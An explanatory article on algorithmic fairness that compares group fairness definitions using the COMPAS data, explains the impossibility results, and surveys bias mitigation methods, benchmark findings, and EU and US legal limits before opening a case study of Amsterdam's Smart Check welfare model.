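*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important mistake in how ProPublica assembled its two-year data, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, but they are still good enough to illustrate the definitions.

Let $A$ be a person's group and $S$ their score. $D$ is 1 if the person is flagged, and $Y$ is 1 if the person is arrested again. Each of the five group definitions requires some proportion to be the same in every group.

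| Definition | What must be equal | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(D=1 \mid A)$, the share flagged | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Equal opportunity | $P(D=0 \mid Y=0, A)$, the share not flagged among people with no new arrest | 55.2% | 76.5% |
| Equalised odds | the above and $P(D=1 \mid Y=1, A)$, the share flagged among people with a new arrest | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Predictive parity | $P(Y=1 \mid D=1, A)$, the share with a new arrest among flagged people | 63.0% | 59.1% |
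| Calibration | $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A)$ for every score $s$ | see below | see below |

*Demographic parity* compares approval rates across groups without considering whether applicants repay. Hardt and colleagues point out that a bank could satisfy it by choosing creditworthy applicants from one group and random applicants from the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. If the groups default at different rates, even a model that predicted every default correctly would violate demographic parity.

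*Equal opportunity* compares only the people who deserve the good outcome. In lending, it requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. For a score that flags risks, this means equal false positive rates. In Broward County, those rates were 44.8% for black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) and others define equal opportunity as equal true positive rates, which is equivalent only if "positive" means the good outcome. *Equalised odds* adds the same requirement for the people who go on to default or reoffend.

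*Predictive parity* requires that the same share of flagged defendants in each group have a new arrest. *Calibration* requires equal rates of new arrest across groups at every score. The table only divides defendants into flagged and unflagged, so it allows only a rough check of calibration. Among unflagged defendants, 35.0% of black defendants and 28.8% of white defendants had a new arrest. The figures for flagged defendants are the same as those for predictive parity. A score can be calibrated and still fail predictive parity at a given cut-off, because the flagged members of one group may have higher scores on average.

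None of these definitions protects a particular person. *Individual fairness*, proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Someone first has to define a distance $d(x, y)$ between any two people $x$ and $y$, running from 0 to 1. If $M(x)$ is the set of probabilities with which $x$ gets each outcome, the condition is

$$\text{distance}\big(M(x), M(y)\big) \le d(x, y)$$

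Two loan applicants at a distance of 0.1 may therefore differ by at most ten percentage points in their chance of approval. Choosing how to measure this distance is difficult. The bank could count two people as similar if they have the same income, or if they have the same income relative to their neighbours. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) raises this problem and mentions a proposal to let a human arbiter judge similarity, which moves the disagreement to the choice of arbiter.

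### What ProPublica and Northpointe each measured

ProPublica in effect tested COMPAS for equalised odds, and concluded in May 2016 that it was biased against black defendants. Its main evidence was the gap in false positive rates and an opposite gap in false negative rates. Among defendants who had a new arrest, COMPAS had missed 48% of those who were white and only 28% of those who were black.

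Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It cited the score's predictive parity, since about 60% of flagged defendants in both groups were arrested again, and its similar overall accuracy for both groups. Northpointe said the unequal error rates naturally resulted from applying an unbiased scoring rule to groups with different score distributions. Other researchers defended the score because it was calibrated.

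In its reply, ProPublica accepted that this was true but called it "not the whole story", because a defendant whom the score wrongly flags sees the errors differently from a judge who wants a reliable flag. Both sides' calculations were correct, at least on the data they shared, but they disagreed about which calculation measures fairness.

### The arithmetic behind the conflict

Chouldechova showed that no adjustment of COMPAS could have satisfied both sides. In a group of $N$ people, $p$ is the base rate, here the share who default or reoffend. The true positive rate (or recall), $TPR$, is the share of those who default or reoffend whom the model flags. The positive predictive value, $PPV$, is the share of flagged people who default or reoffend, and $FPR$ is the false positive rate.

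The model correctly flags $TPR \times pN$ people. For every correct flag there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ false ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false flags, and dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people who don't default gives

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times TPR$$

If two groups have the same $PPV$ and $TPR$ but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose the bank's model now has a $PPV$ and a $TPR$ of 0.8 for both groups, and each group has 1,000 customers. In group B, 500 customers default. The model flags 400 of them, and a $PPV$ of 0.8 means that it also flags 100 of the 500 who repay, a false positive rate of 20%. In group A, only 200 customers default. The model flags 160 of them and 40 of the 800 who repay, a false positive rate of 5%. A customer who repays is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in group B as in group A, even though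 the $PPV$ and $TPR$ are the same for both groups.

The bank can choose which equality to give up:

- It can lower group B's false positive rate to 5% and keep $PPV$ at 0.8 if it catches only 100 of that group's 500 defaulters.
- It can keep catching 80% of defaulters in both groups and flag only 5% of reliable customers in each, but then a flag is 94% reliable in group B and 80% in group A. This also requires better predictions for group B than the bank may be able to make.
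- It can raise group A's false positive rate to 20%, which makes half of that group's flags wrong.

Chouldechova calculates that equalising COMPAS's false positive rates at the same $PPV$ would have meant missing about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They require calibration, in the strict sense that a score of 30% means a 30% risk in each group. They also want people who default to have the same average score $x$ in both groups, and people who repay to have the same average score $y$. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate:

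$$px + (1-p)y = p, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{y}{1-x}$$

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must also be equal unless $y$ is 0 and $x$ is 1, which means the model predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly. Approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

These exceptions also apply to Chouldechova's result, though there the model only has to avoid false positives. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all the conditions but don't guarantee it. In the bank's first test, 10% of each group defaulted but the false positive rates were 10% and 30%, so that gap was not mathematically necessary.

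The trade-off can also be large or small. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, add up the departures from Kleinberg and colleagues' three conditions, with suitable weights. For any score that is calibrated over the whole population, the total is

$$\text{mean squared error} \times \big(P(B \mid Y=1) - P(B \mid Y=0)\big)$$

The second factor is group B's share of the defaulters minus its share of the people who repay. In the last example, the shares are 71% and 38%, a difference of 0.33. Multiplying this by the mean squared error of 0.12 gives a total of about 0.04. A fairness method that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move this amount from one kind of unfairness to another. Halving the error halves the total. Departures in opposite directions can cancel out in this sum, so the total can be small even when individual departures are large.

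However, better training alone won't equalise error rates. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, show that ordinary training often produces calibrated scores, and that scores violate equalised odds and demographic parity more strongly as they approach the best possible score. This fits Elzayn and Goldin's formula, because any unfairness left in a calibrated score must appear as unequal average scores.

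Researchers have since looked for ways around the conflict. One is to calibrate the score and then equalise the error rates of the decisions based on it, which is sometimes possible but gives up predictive parity. Another is to drop the assumption that base rates are fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and predictive parity can hold together if people change their behaviour in response to the rule. Chouldechova's formula still applies, so unless the rule produces no false positives, the changes in behaviour must make the base rates equal. A bank can encourage repayment to some extent, but it probably can't remove a large gap in repayment rates caused by differences in wealth. Adding more criteria doesn't resolve the conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the earlier results, each about a fixed combination of criteria,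 to every finite list of criteria.

### The case for equal error rates

People who give priority to equal error rates start with the people harmed by mistakes. Suppose a judge sentences every flagged defendant to 12 months in prison and the others to none. With the rates from Broward County, black defendants who wouldn't have been arrested again spend 5.4 months in prison on average, and white ones 2.8, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups. Chouldechova shows that this gap always equals the difference in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties.

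Hardt and colleagues also argue that requiring a bank to have equal error rates across groups gives it an incentive to collect better data about a minority group, because the bank then bears the consequences of predicting poorly for that group.

Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a high false positive rate often isn't caused by poor predictions. They trained a model to predict violent reoffending in Broward County. It ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76% of the time for black defendants and 75% for white defendants, but black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. They could equalise the rates by making predictions for black defendants worse, until the ranking was right only 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

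False positive rates can also improve without making anyone better off. Suppose the police start arresting many black people for minor drug offences, and 1,000 of them enter the data with low scores and no later arrest. The false positive rate for black defendants falls from 45% to 29%, because there are still 805 false positives but the number of black defendants with no later arrest rises from 1,795 to 2,795.

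These replies make a convincing case against judging a model's quality by its error rates, but they don't fully answer the complaint about who bears the burden. That complaint can be legitimate even when the model uses its data as well as possible.

### The case for one cut-off

Corbett-Davies and Goel would have the developer estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes if they help, and apply the same cut-off to everyone. The cut-off follows from costs and benefits. If a repaid loan earns the bank €500 and a default costs it €4,500, lending pays off when

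$$(1-r) \times 500 > r \times 4{,}500$$

which holds for any risk $r$ below 10%. Using different cut-offs would mean refusing some applicants in one group while accepting riskier ones in the other.

For COMPAS, Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which gives a risk cut-off of 25%. Equal false positive rates would then require cut-offs of about 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (One sentence of their paper assigns these figures to the opposite groups, but the rest of the argument works only this way round.) Some white defendants would be jailed at a risk that society considers acceptable, and some black defendants would be released at a risk that it considers too high. Those releases would harm black communities if, as Corbett-Davies and Goel argue, the victims of violent crime mostly come from the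 offender's own community.

They don't regard calibration as sufficient, though. Suppose half the applicants in a poor district have a 5% risk of default and the other half 35%. A bank that looks only at the postcode gives them all a score of 20%, which is perfectly calibrated, and refuses everyone. This resembles *redlining*, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, and a bank could use it to discriminate if most people in the district belong to a minority.

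The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* and argues that none of the usual group measures except calibration is necessary for fairness. In his example, people receive coins, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and are randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The algorithm predicts heads if the labelled chance is above one half.

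| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

Nobody has treated the people in room B unfairly, and their coins are just harder to predict. The algorithm still violates demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity, despite equal base rates.

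Hedden acknowledges that ethnic groups differ from rooms. A history of oppression can affect people's income, neighbourhood and criminal record, whereas the room has no effect on the coin. A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that his example shows the criteria aren't necessary for every system, but argues that it doesn't carry over to most systems in use today, where some of the criteria might still be necessary. The coins also come with correct labels, which neither the bank nor the courts have.

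Others doubt that calibration deserves special status. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen observes that we don't usually think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it isn't calibrated, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. People also belong to several groups at once, and a score calibrated for women and for black people may not be calibrated for black women.

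### Choosing by the harm

A third view is that the right definition depends on what a mistake does to people. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that developers have to choose between ethical trade-offs for each use, since no measure is perfect. When people who are flagged can go to prison, the false positive rate deserves the most attention. Some US risk scores are instead meant to direct help to the people most likely to reoffend, so missing someone does more harm than flagging someone wrongly. Demographic parity may suit university admissions if the law requires each group to receive a proportional share of places.

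If the right definition of fairness depends on context, a developer could claim that the context calls for whichever definition its model already meets. Northpointe and ProPublica could each have claimed that the context supported its definition. Writing down the possible harms and how much each one matters before anyone measures the model can help prevent this.

Corbett-Davies and Goel's method does something similar by putting a value on each kind of mistake. They accept that different cut-offs could be justified if detention did more harm in one group than in another. Hedden also allows for different cut-offs, or for changes outside the algorithm such as criminal justice reform, without changing the prediction itself. In practice, the disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears, and is mostly about whether unequal error rates are wrong in themselves or only when they cause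 harm not already counted in the costs and benefits.

The quality of the bank's records may matter more than which definition of fairness it chooses. If the repayment records are sound, a single cut-off wrongly refuses the fewest people for a given level of losses, and a large gap in error rates is a reason to look for missing inputs or poor data. But if the records wrongly list many reliable customers in group B as defaulters, a calibrated score will repeat the mistake. Equalising error rates won't correct it either, because the bank would calculate those rates from the same records.

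## Algorithms that build fairness into a prediction model

A developer who has chosen a definition of fairness can apply it to the training data, the training process or the finished model's decisions. The table shows what each kind of method needs and produces.

| When | Starting material | Result | Use of the protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Labelled records | Weighted or altered records that go into ordinary training | While preparing the data |
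| During training | Labelled records and a training program the developer can steer | A model with limited inequality | While training |
| After training | A finished model's scores, and people whose outcomes are known | A separate decision rule for each group | For every new applicant |

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), which tests eight such methods, also includes methods that combine several models or several of these stages.

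### Giving records different weights

Suppose a company wants to train a model on its past hiring decisions. It had 100 male and 100 female applicants, and hired 60 of the men and 30 of the women. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a method called *reweighing*, which gives each record the weight

$$W(a,y) = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}$$

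Here $P(a)$ is the share of records from group $a$, $P(y)$ is the share with outcome $y$, and $P(a,y)$ is the share with both. The top of the fraction is the share that would have both if sex and hiring were unrelated.

Half the applicants are men and the company hired 45% of all applicants, so hired men would make up 22.5% of the records if sex made no difference. They actually make up 30%, which gives them a weight of 0.225/0.3 = 0.75. The same calculation gives the other weights.

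| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Hired women | 30 | 1.5 | 45 |
| Rejected men | 40 | 1.375 | 55 |
| Rejected women | 70 | about 0.79 | 55 |

The training program multiplies the loss on each record by its weight, so a hired woman's record has twice as much effect on the parameters as a hired man's. In the weighted data, men and women have the same hiring rate. The records don't change, and the company doesn't need to know an applicant's sex when it uses the model.

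If a training program can't use weights, the company can duplicate some records and leave out others until the four groups have the sizes in the last column. Kamiran and Calders also tried changing the labels. In this example the company would relabel 15 rejected women as hired and 15 hired men as rejected, which leaves 45 of each hired. To find the borderline cases, it would score the applicants with a model trained on the original records, then choose the rejected women with the highest scores and the hired men with the lowest.

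A model trained on balanced data can still make biased decisions. For example, it may prefer men if it learns to favour applicants without career breaks and more women than men have had career breaks.

### Adjusting penalties until the model meets a limit

Reweighing fixes the weights before anyone knows what the model will do with them. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, instead keep changing the weights in response to the model's predictions. They treat training as a game between two players, a learner that tries to keep a total cost low and an opponent that sets penalties to make it high:

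$$\min_{Q}\;\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\Big[\text{err}(Q) + \sum_k \lambda_k\,\big(v_k(Q) - c_k\big)\Big]$$

$Q$ is a mixture of models and $\text{err}(Q)$ is its error rate. Each $v_k(Q)$ measures one inequality, such as how far the share of men the model would hire exceeds the share of all applicants it would hire. The developer sets $c_k$, the largest inequality allowed, and $\lambda_k$ is the penalty for exceeding it. The opponent does best with a penalty of zero while an inequality stays within its limit. If the inequality exceeds the limit, the opponent raises the penalty, up to a fixed cap on the total of all penalties.

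For the hiring model, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model.
2. Measure the inequalities in its predictions.
3. Raise the penalties for limits that the model exceeds, and lower the others.
4. Convert the penalties into a cost for each possible prediction on each record, and train a new model to minimise those costs.
5. Repeat until neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing its choice.

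Suppose any wrong prediction adds 1 to the loss, and the current penalties add 0.2 for predicting "hire" for a man and subtract 0.2 for a woman. For a man whom the company hired, "hire" has a loss of 0.2 and "reject" has a loss of 1, so his record gets a weight equal to the difference, 0.8. Similarly, hired women and rejected men get 1.2, and rejected women get 0.8. The pattern resembles reweighing, except that the algorithm keeps adjusting the weights until the trained models meet the limit. If the penalty rises above 1, predicting "hire" for a hired man has a higher loss than predicting "reject", so the method has in effect changed his label.

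This approach works with demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. It doesn't work with calibration or predictive parity, because these compare people who received the same prediction, and that group changes with every new model.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on data about incomes, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. It generally matched or outperformed the methods they compared it with. Reweighing, one of those methods, often left substantial inequality. Almost all the methods could greatly reduce inequality with little loss of accuracy, though the loss was larger on the Dutch occupation data.

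The final result is a mixture of the models from every round, and the system picks one at random for each decision. Two identical applicants can therefore get different answers. A developer who finds this unacceptable can instead try a range of penalties and choose a single model, but four groups already produce too many combinations of penalties to try.

The method mathematically guarantees that inequality among new applicants will be close to the limit. How close depends on the number of records from each group. The margin usually shrinks with the square root of that number, so it is about ten times as wide for a group with 100 records as for one with 10,000.

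### A second model that guesses the group

In *adversarial debiasing*, the developer trains a second model, the "adversary", alongside the main one to predict each person's group from the main model's output. If the adversary does no better than it would without that output, the output reveals nothing about the group. Despite its name, the technique does not defend a model against attackers.

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), the second model's inputs depend on the definition of fairness. It receives only the main model's output for demographic parity, and also the correct label for equalised odds. When the label is included, the main model's output helps the second model predict the group only if that output contains information about the group that the label doesn't.

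The second model learns by ordinary gradient steps. Let $g_P$ be the gradient of the main model's own loss and $g_A$ the gradient of the second model's loss, both with respect to the main model's parameters. The main model's parameters then change by

$$-\eta\,\big(g_P - \text{proj}_{g_A}\,g_P - \alpha\, g_A\big)$$

The middle term removes the part of $g_P$ that lies along $g_A$, so that improving the predictions doesn't also make the group easier to guess. The last term makes the group harder to guess, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly.

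Suppose a model has two parameters, with $g_P = (3, 4)$, $g_A = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 1$. An ordinary step would be in the direction (−3, −4), which lowers both losses. Subtracting the projection of $g_P$ onto $g_A$ leaves (0, 4), and subtracting $g_A$ gives (−1, 4), so the actual step is in the direction (1, −4). The change in the second parameter still improves the predictions, while the change in the first makes the group harder to infer from them.

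Zhang and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, by predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. The method brought the error rates of men and women close together, and accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. But training was unstable, so they had to increase $\alpha$ gradually and shrink the step size, and they warn that the wrong settings quickly make training fail. The method also depends on the second model being good enough, because a weak one may fail to guess the group even when the information is there.

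### Separate cut-offs after training

The simplest methods leave the model unchanged and adjust how the bank uses its scores. To achieve equal opportunity, the bank needs only one cut-off per group, chosen so that it approves the same share of the people who would repay in each group.

Equalised odds is harder because the bank must also approve the same share of defaulters in each group. Suppose it can choose among these cut-offs for group A:

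| Cut-off for group A | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 10% |
| Medium | 80% | 20% |
| Lenient | 90% | 40% |

The score predicts repayment less accurately for group B, where the best cut-off approves 70% of repayers and 20% of defaulters. No cut-off for group A gives the same two approval rates.

Hardt and colleagues solve this with a randomised rule. The bank approves everyone in group A above the strict cut-off and refuses everyone below the lenient one. It approves each applicant in between with a probability of one third. The rule approves 60% + 30%/3 = 70% of repayers and 10% + 30%/3 = 20% of defaulters, the same rates as in group B. The medium cut-off would approve more of group A's repayers and no more defaulters, so the bank deliberately uses the score less well than it could.

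They estimated what this would cost a lender, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 for people in four ethnic groups. They assumed lending was profitable if at least 82% of borrowers with a given score kept up payments on all their accounts. The table gives profit as a share of the maximum, which the lender gets by setting the most profitable cut-off for each group.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
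|---|---|
| Same cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity costs less than equalised odds because the lender can still take advantage of more accurate scores for white applicants.

A bank needs only the scores, groups and outcomes of past customers to set the cut-offs, so it can do this even with a score it buys from another company and can't inspect. Hardt and colleagues recommend trying better inputs and more data first, and adjusting the cut-offs only when that is no longer possible.

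### Comparing methods that start from different models

Many papers report that a new method beats adjusted cut-offs, but the comparison is often unfair. Suppose a researcher applies a new training method to a powerful type of model and gets 81% accuracy, with error rates that differ by 5 points between groups. For comparison, the researcher adjusts the cut-offs of a simpler model and gets 78% accuracy with no difference in error rates. The new method's accuracy is 3 points higher, but if the powerful model had 83% accuracy without any fairness method and the simpler one had 79%, the new method reduced accuracy by 2 points and the adjusted cut-offs reduced it by only 1. The new method also left a difference in error rates between groups, and allowing such a difference usually makes high accuracy easier to reach.

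Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compare fairness methods in a way that accounts for differences in both the underlying scores and the level of inequality. They take a model trained with a fairness method and choose new cut-offs for each group to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. This step, which they call *unprocessing*, shows how good the underlying scores are. They then adjust the cut-offs again to compare models at the same level of inequality.

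They trained 11,000 models in 11 scenarios, using US survey datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records each. In each scenario they combined four standard types of model with five fairness methods where possible, and tried 50 settings for every combination. They then picked the model with the most accurate scores, regardless of fairness, and adjusted its cut-offs to allow different amounts of inequality in error rates.

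In every scenario, the cut-off method matched or beat all the other models at every level of inequality, within the margin of error. The result is strong, though Hardt also helped invent the method. The data consisted only of tables, on which standard models probably predict about as well as possible, and results may differ for images and text.

Training with a fairness method sometimes helped. In three of the five main tasks, such a method produced the model with the best scores, and adjusting that model's cut-offs gave the best results. Extra computation may be one reason, since the reductions algorithm took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

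*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) reports a similar result. It compares decision rules applied to an ordinary model's probabilities with a training method that balances accuracy against demographic parity. On the Adult data, the decision rules gave clearly better combinations of accuracy and fairness.

### Results with standard software

In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied 17 methods to eight tasks and seven types of model, repeating each combination 50 times. The methods significantly reduced performance in 53% of cases, averaged over 11 performance measures. They significantly improved fairness in only 46% of cases, averaged over four fairness measures. Both performance and fairness got worse in 25% of cases.

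To judge whether a method's gain in fairness justified its loss of performance, the researchers compared it with a deliberately crude baseline that replaces a random share of a model's predictions with the most common answer. Replacing every prediction would treat the groups equally but make the model useless. A sensible method should lose less performance than the baseline for the same gain in fairness.

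Reweighing did so, or improved both fairness and performance, in 77% of cases, the highest rate among the 17 methods. The lowest was 13%. Another method, which rewrites the inputs to hide the protected attribute, improved fairness most often, in 71% of cases, but caused a large loss of performance in 89% of cases.

Adjusting decisions after training did much worse in Chen and colleagues' study than in Cruz and Hardt's, probably because Chen and colleagues tested a version of equalised odds that changes finished yes-or-no decisions at random, without using the scores. It may reverse a decision about a very safe applicant as readily as one about a borderline case. Kamiran and Calders had already found that changing decisions by score loses much less accuracy than changing them at random. A bank that uses ready-made fairness software should therefore check which version it contains.

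The datasets are another weakness. Chen and colleagues included the COMPAS data and a German credit dataset with only 1,000 records. Cruz and Hardt left out the COMPAS data because it contains errors, and the German data because the records date from 1973–1975 and don't reliably show a person's sex. Chen and colleagues also used default settings for the simpler models, whereas Cruz and Hardt tried many settings for each method.

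Newer benchmarks examine more closely how bias mitigation methods are tuned and which groups they harm. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), which covers models that process images, criticises an earlier benchmark for not tuning the methods systematically. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight methods on tabular data and found that gains for one group came with losses for another.

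### Lost accuracy and levelling down

Kamiran and Calders calculate how much accuracy a model loses if it starts out perfect. In the hiring example, such a model would reproduce all 200 past decisions, including the 30-point gap between men and women. Closing the gap means changing at least 30 decisions, for example by hiring 30 more women, so measured accuracy falls to 85%.

But the company measures accuracy against its own past decisions. If it had rejected exactly those 30 women out of prejudice, the new model would be right about everyone and the measured loss of accuracy would not be real. Accuracy may also not fall if the original model had learned too little about a group and the fairness method corrects this. In Cruz and Hardt's tests, some models trained with fairness methods were more accurate on new data than ordinary models of the same type.

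An algorithm can also achieve equality by making results worse for the better-off group without helping the worse-off group, which philosophers call *levelling down*. Zhang and colleagues' experiment comes close to this. The table shows how many people their model predicted to be high earners.

| | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Women who were high earners (590) | 325 | 327 |
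| Men who were high earners (3,256) | 2,062 | 1,840 |
| Women who were not (4,831) | 120 | 313 |
| Men who were not (7,604) | 697 | 533 |

If a high prediction meant getting a loan, 222 fewer high-income men and only two more high-income women would get one. The rates for high earners are now nearly equal, at 57% for men and 55% for women, but almost entirely because fewer men would get loans. Another 193 lower-income women would also get loans, though whether that is good for them depends on whether they could repay.

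Fairness methods can disadvantage people in every group. In Hardt and colleagues' study, equalised odds made the lender more cautious, so reliable applicants from all four ethnic groups found it slightly harder to get a loan. *Software Fairness Dilemma* cites research on images in which fairness methods lowered performance for all groups, especially the privileged one.

Whether a loss for one group is acceptable depends partly on what the model distributes. A company with 90 jobs to fill can't hire more women without hiring fewer men, but diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent a correct diagnosis for another. Lowering a medical model's accuracy for white patients to match its accuracy for black patients helps nobody. A single measure of inequality doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a developer should compare each group's error rates before and after the fairness adjustment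 and limit how much any of them may rise.

### Groups within groups

A model can treat men and women equally, and two ethnic groups equally, and still treat some combinations of sex and ethnicity badly. Suppose a bank's model approves 70% of the men in group A and 70% of the women in group B, but only 50% of the women in A and 50% of the men in B. If the four subgroups are the same size, the model approves 60% of each sex and 60% of each ethnic group, so it satisfies demographic parity when each attribute is checked separately.

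Chen and colleagues point out that most methods handle each protected attribute separately, and they tested the methods that way. *Subgroup fairness* extends the fairness requirement to combinations of attributes. The direct approach is to treat each combination as its own group, as Agarwal and colleagues did with two sexes and two ethnic categories.

The number of combinations grows quickly, however. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 groups, and some will have very few records. If a bank has data on 50 reliable customers from one group and wrongly flagged 10 of them, the measured false positive rate is 20%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. Equalising such rates would partly fit the model to random variation in the data.

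There is also more inequality to remove when there are more groups. On Cruz and Hardt's income data, the most accurate model had a gap in error rates of 16 percentage points with two ethnic groups and 38 percentage points with four.

### New applicants and wrong labels

The guarantees apply only to people from the same population as the data. Suppose a bank sets group B's cut-off so that it refuses 10% of reliable applicants, the same share as in group A. A large employer then closes, and the scores of many people in group B who would still repay fall just below the cut-off. The bank might now refuse 20% of reliable applicants in group B, even though the model and the rule haven't changed.

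The bank may not notice for a long time. In Hardt and colleagues' data, establishing who had defaulted took 18 to 24 months. The bank can monitor approval rates immediately, but they don't show how many refusals were mistakes.

Reweighing makes the hiring rates in prejudiced records equal, but it doesn't correct wrong labels, which are a more basic problem. Suppose the company should have hired 60 women but rejected 30 of them. Those 30 records are still labeled "rejected", and with a weight of about 0.79 each they still train the model to reject women with similar qualifications. The extra weight goes to the women the company did hire. If the company held women to a different standard, for instance by hiring only those without children, the model may learn that standard even more strongly.

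Relabelling 15 of the rejected women might correct some of the mistakes, but the model that selects them has learned from the same prejudiced decisions. Limiting error rates doesn't help either, because the rates are calculated from the same records. The company needs other evidence of who would have done the job well, such as a review of old applications by people who can't see the applicant's sex.

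### Collecting and using protected attributes

All these methods require data on which group each person belongs to, at least during training. The law often treats collecting this information and using it in a decision as separate questions.

In the EU, the AI Act's exception for bias correction, Article 4a, mainly concerns the collection of sensitive data. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains its conditions. A provider of a high-risk system may process sensitive data only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. The provider must limit reuse of the sensitive data, protect it with up-to-date security and delete it once the bias has been corrected. The article also covers other AI systems and organisations that merely use a high-risk system, if the bias could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to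 illegal discrimination. The article doesn't itself require anyone to look for bias.

The European Commission originally proposed allowing special categories of data, such as ethnic origin and health, to be processed for bias checks whenever this was "necessary". In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that the exception remain narrowly defined and limited to "strictly necessary" processing, as the National Law Review reports, and the Council and Parliament adopted the stricter wording. Sex and age aren't special categories, so a bank doesn't need this exception to check for bias against women, although ordinary data protection law still applies.

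These conditions fit methods that need the attribute only during training. A bank could use ethnic data to reweight its records, train the model, check the result and delete the data. If it instead set a separate cut-off for each ethnic group, it would have to know every new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as it used the model, which seems hard to reconcile with the duty to delete the data.

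Being allowed to process an attribute to correct bias also doesn't mean being allowed to base decisions on it. Kamiran and Calders cite a European Court of Justice ruling that, from December 2012, stopped insurers from charging women less than men, even though male drivers had more accidents and using sex made predictions more accurate.

US law raises similar obstacles. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other attributes. Outside mortgage lending, rules under the Act have generally barred lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex, which makes unequal treatment harder to detect. For employment tests, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

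US employment guidelines have used a measure much like demographic parity as a warning sign. Under the "four-fifths rule", which Agarwal and colleagues quote, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate of the group selected most often. In the hiring example, women's rate of 30% is half of men's 60%, so the employer has a reason to reduce the gap but can't simply lower the cut-off for women on a test.

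US practice varies, and Wisconsin's courts use separate risk tools for women and men. But in lending and hiring, the method that did best in Cruz and Hardt's tests is probably the hardest to defend legally, because it openly applies different rules to different groups. Reweighing and the reductions method let a company apply one model to everyone without asking which group they belong to. That probably lowers the legal risk but doesn't remove it, because the company still used group membership to train the model.

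## Fairness measures tried on a welfare system and on language models

Amsterdam tried reweighing on a model that screened real welfare applications. The city documented the attempt in unusual detail and shared its code and results with journalists from Lighthouse Reports (an investigative newsroom), MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The journalists published their findings in June 2025.

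### What Smart Check predicted

Amsterdam began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019, the year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to do better, and according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), its aim was less to catch fraudsters than to keep people out of debt, because anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess.

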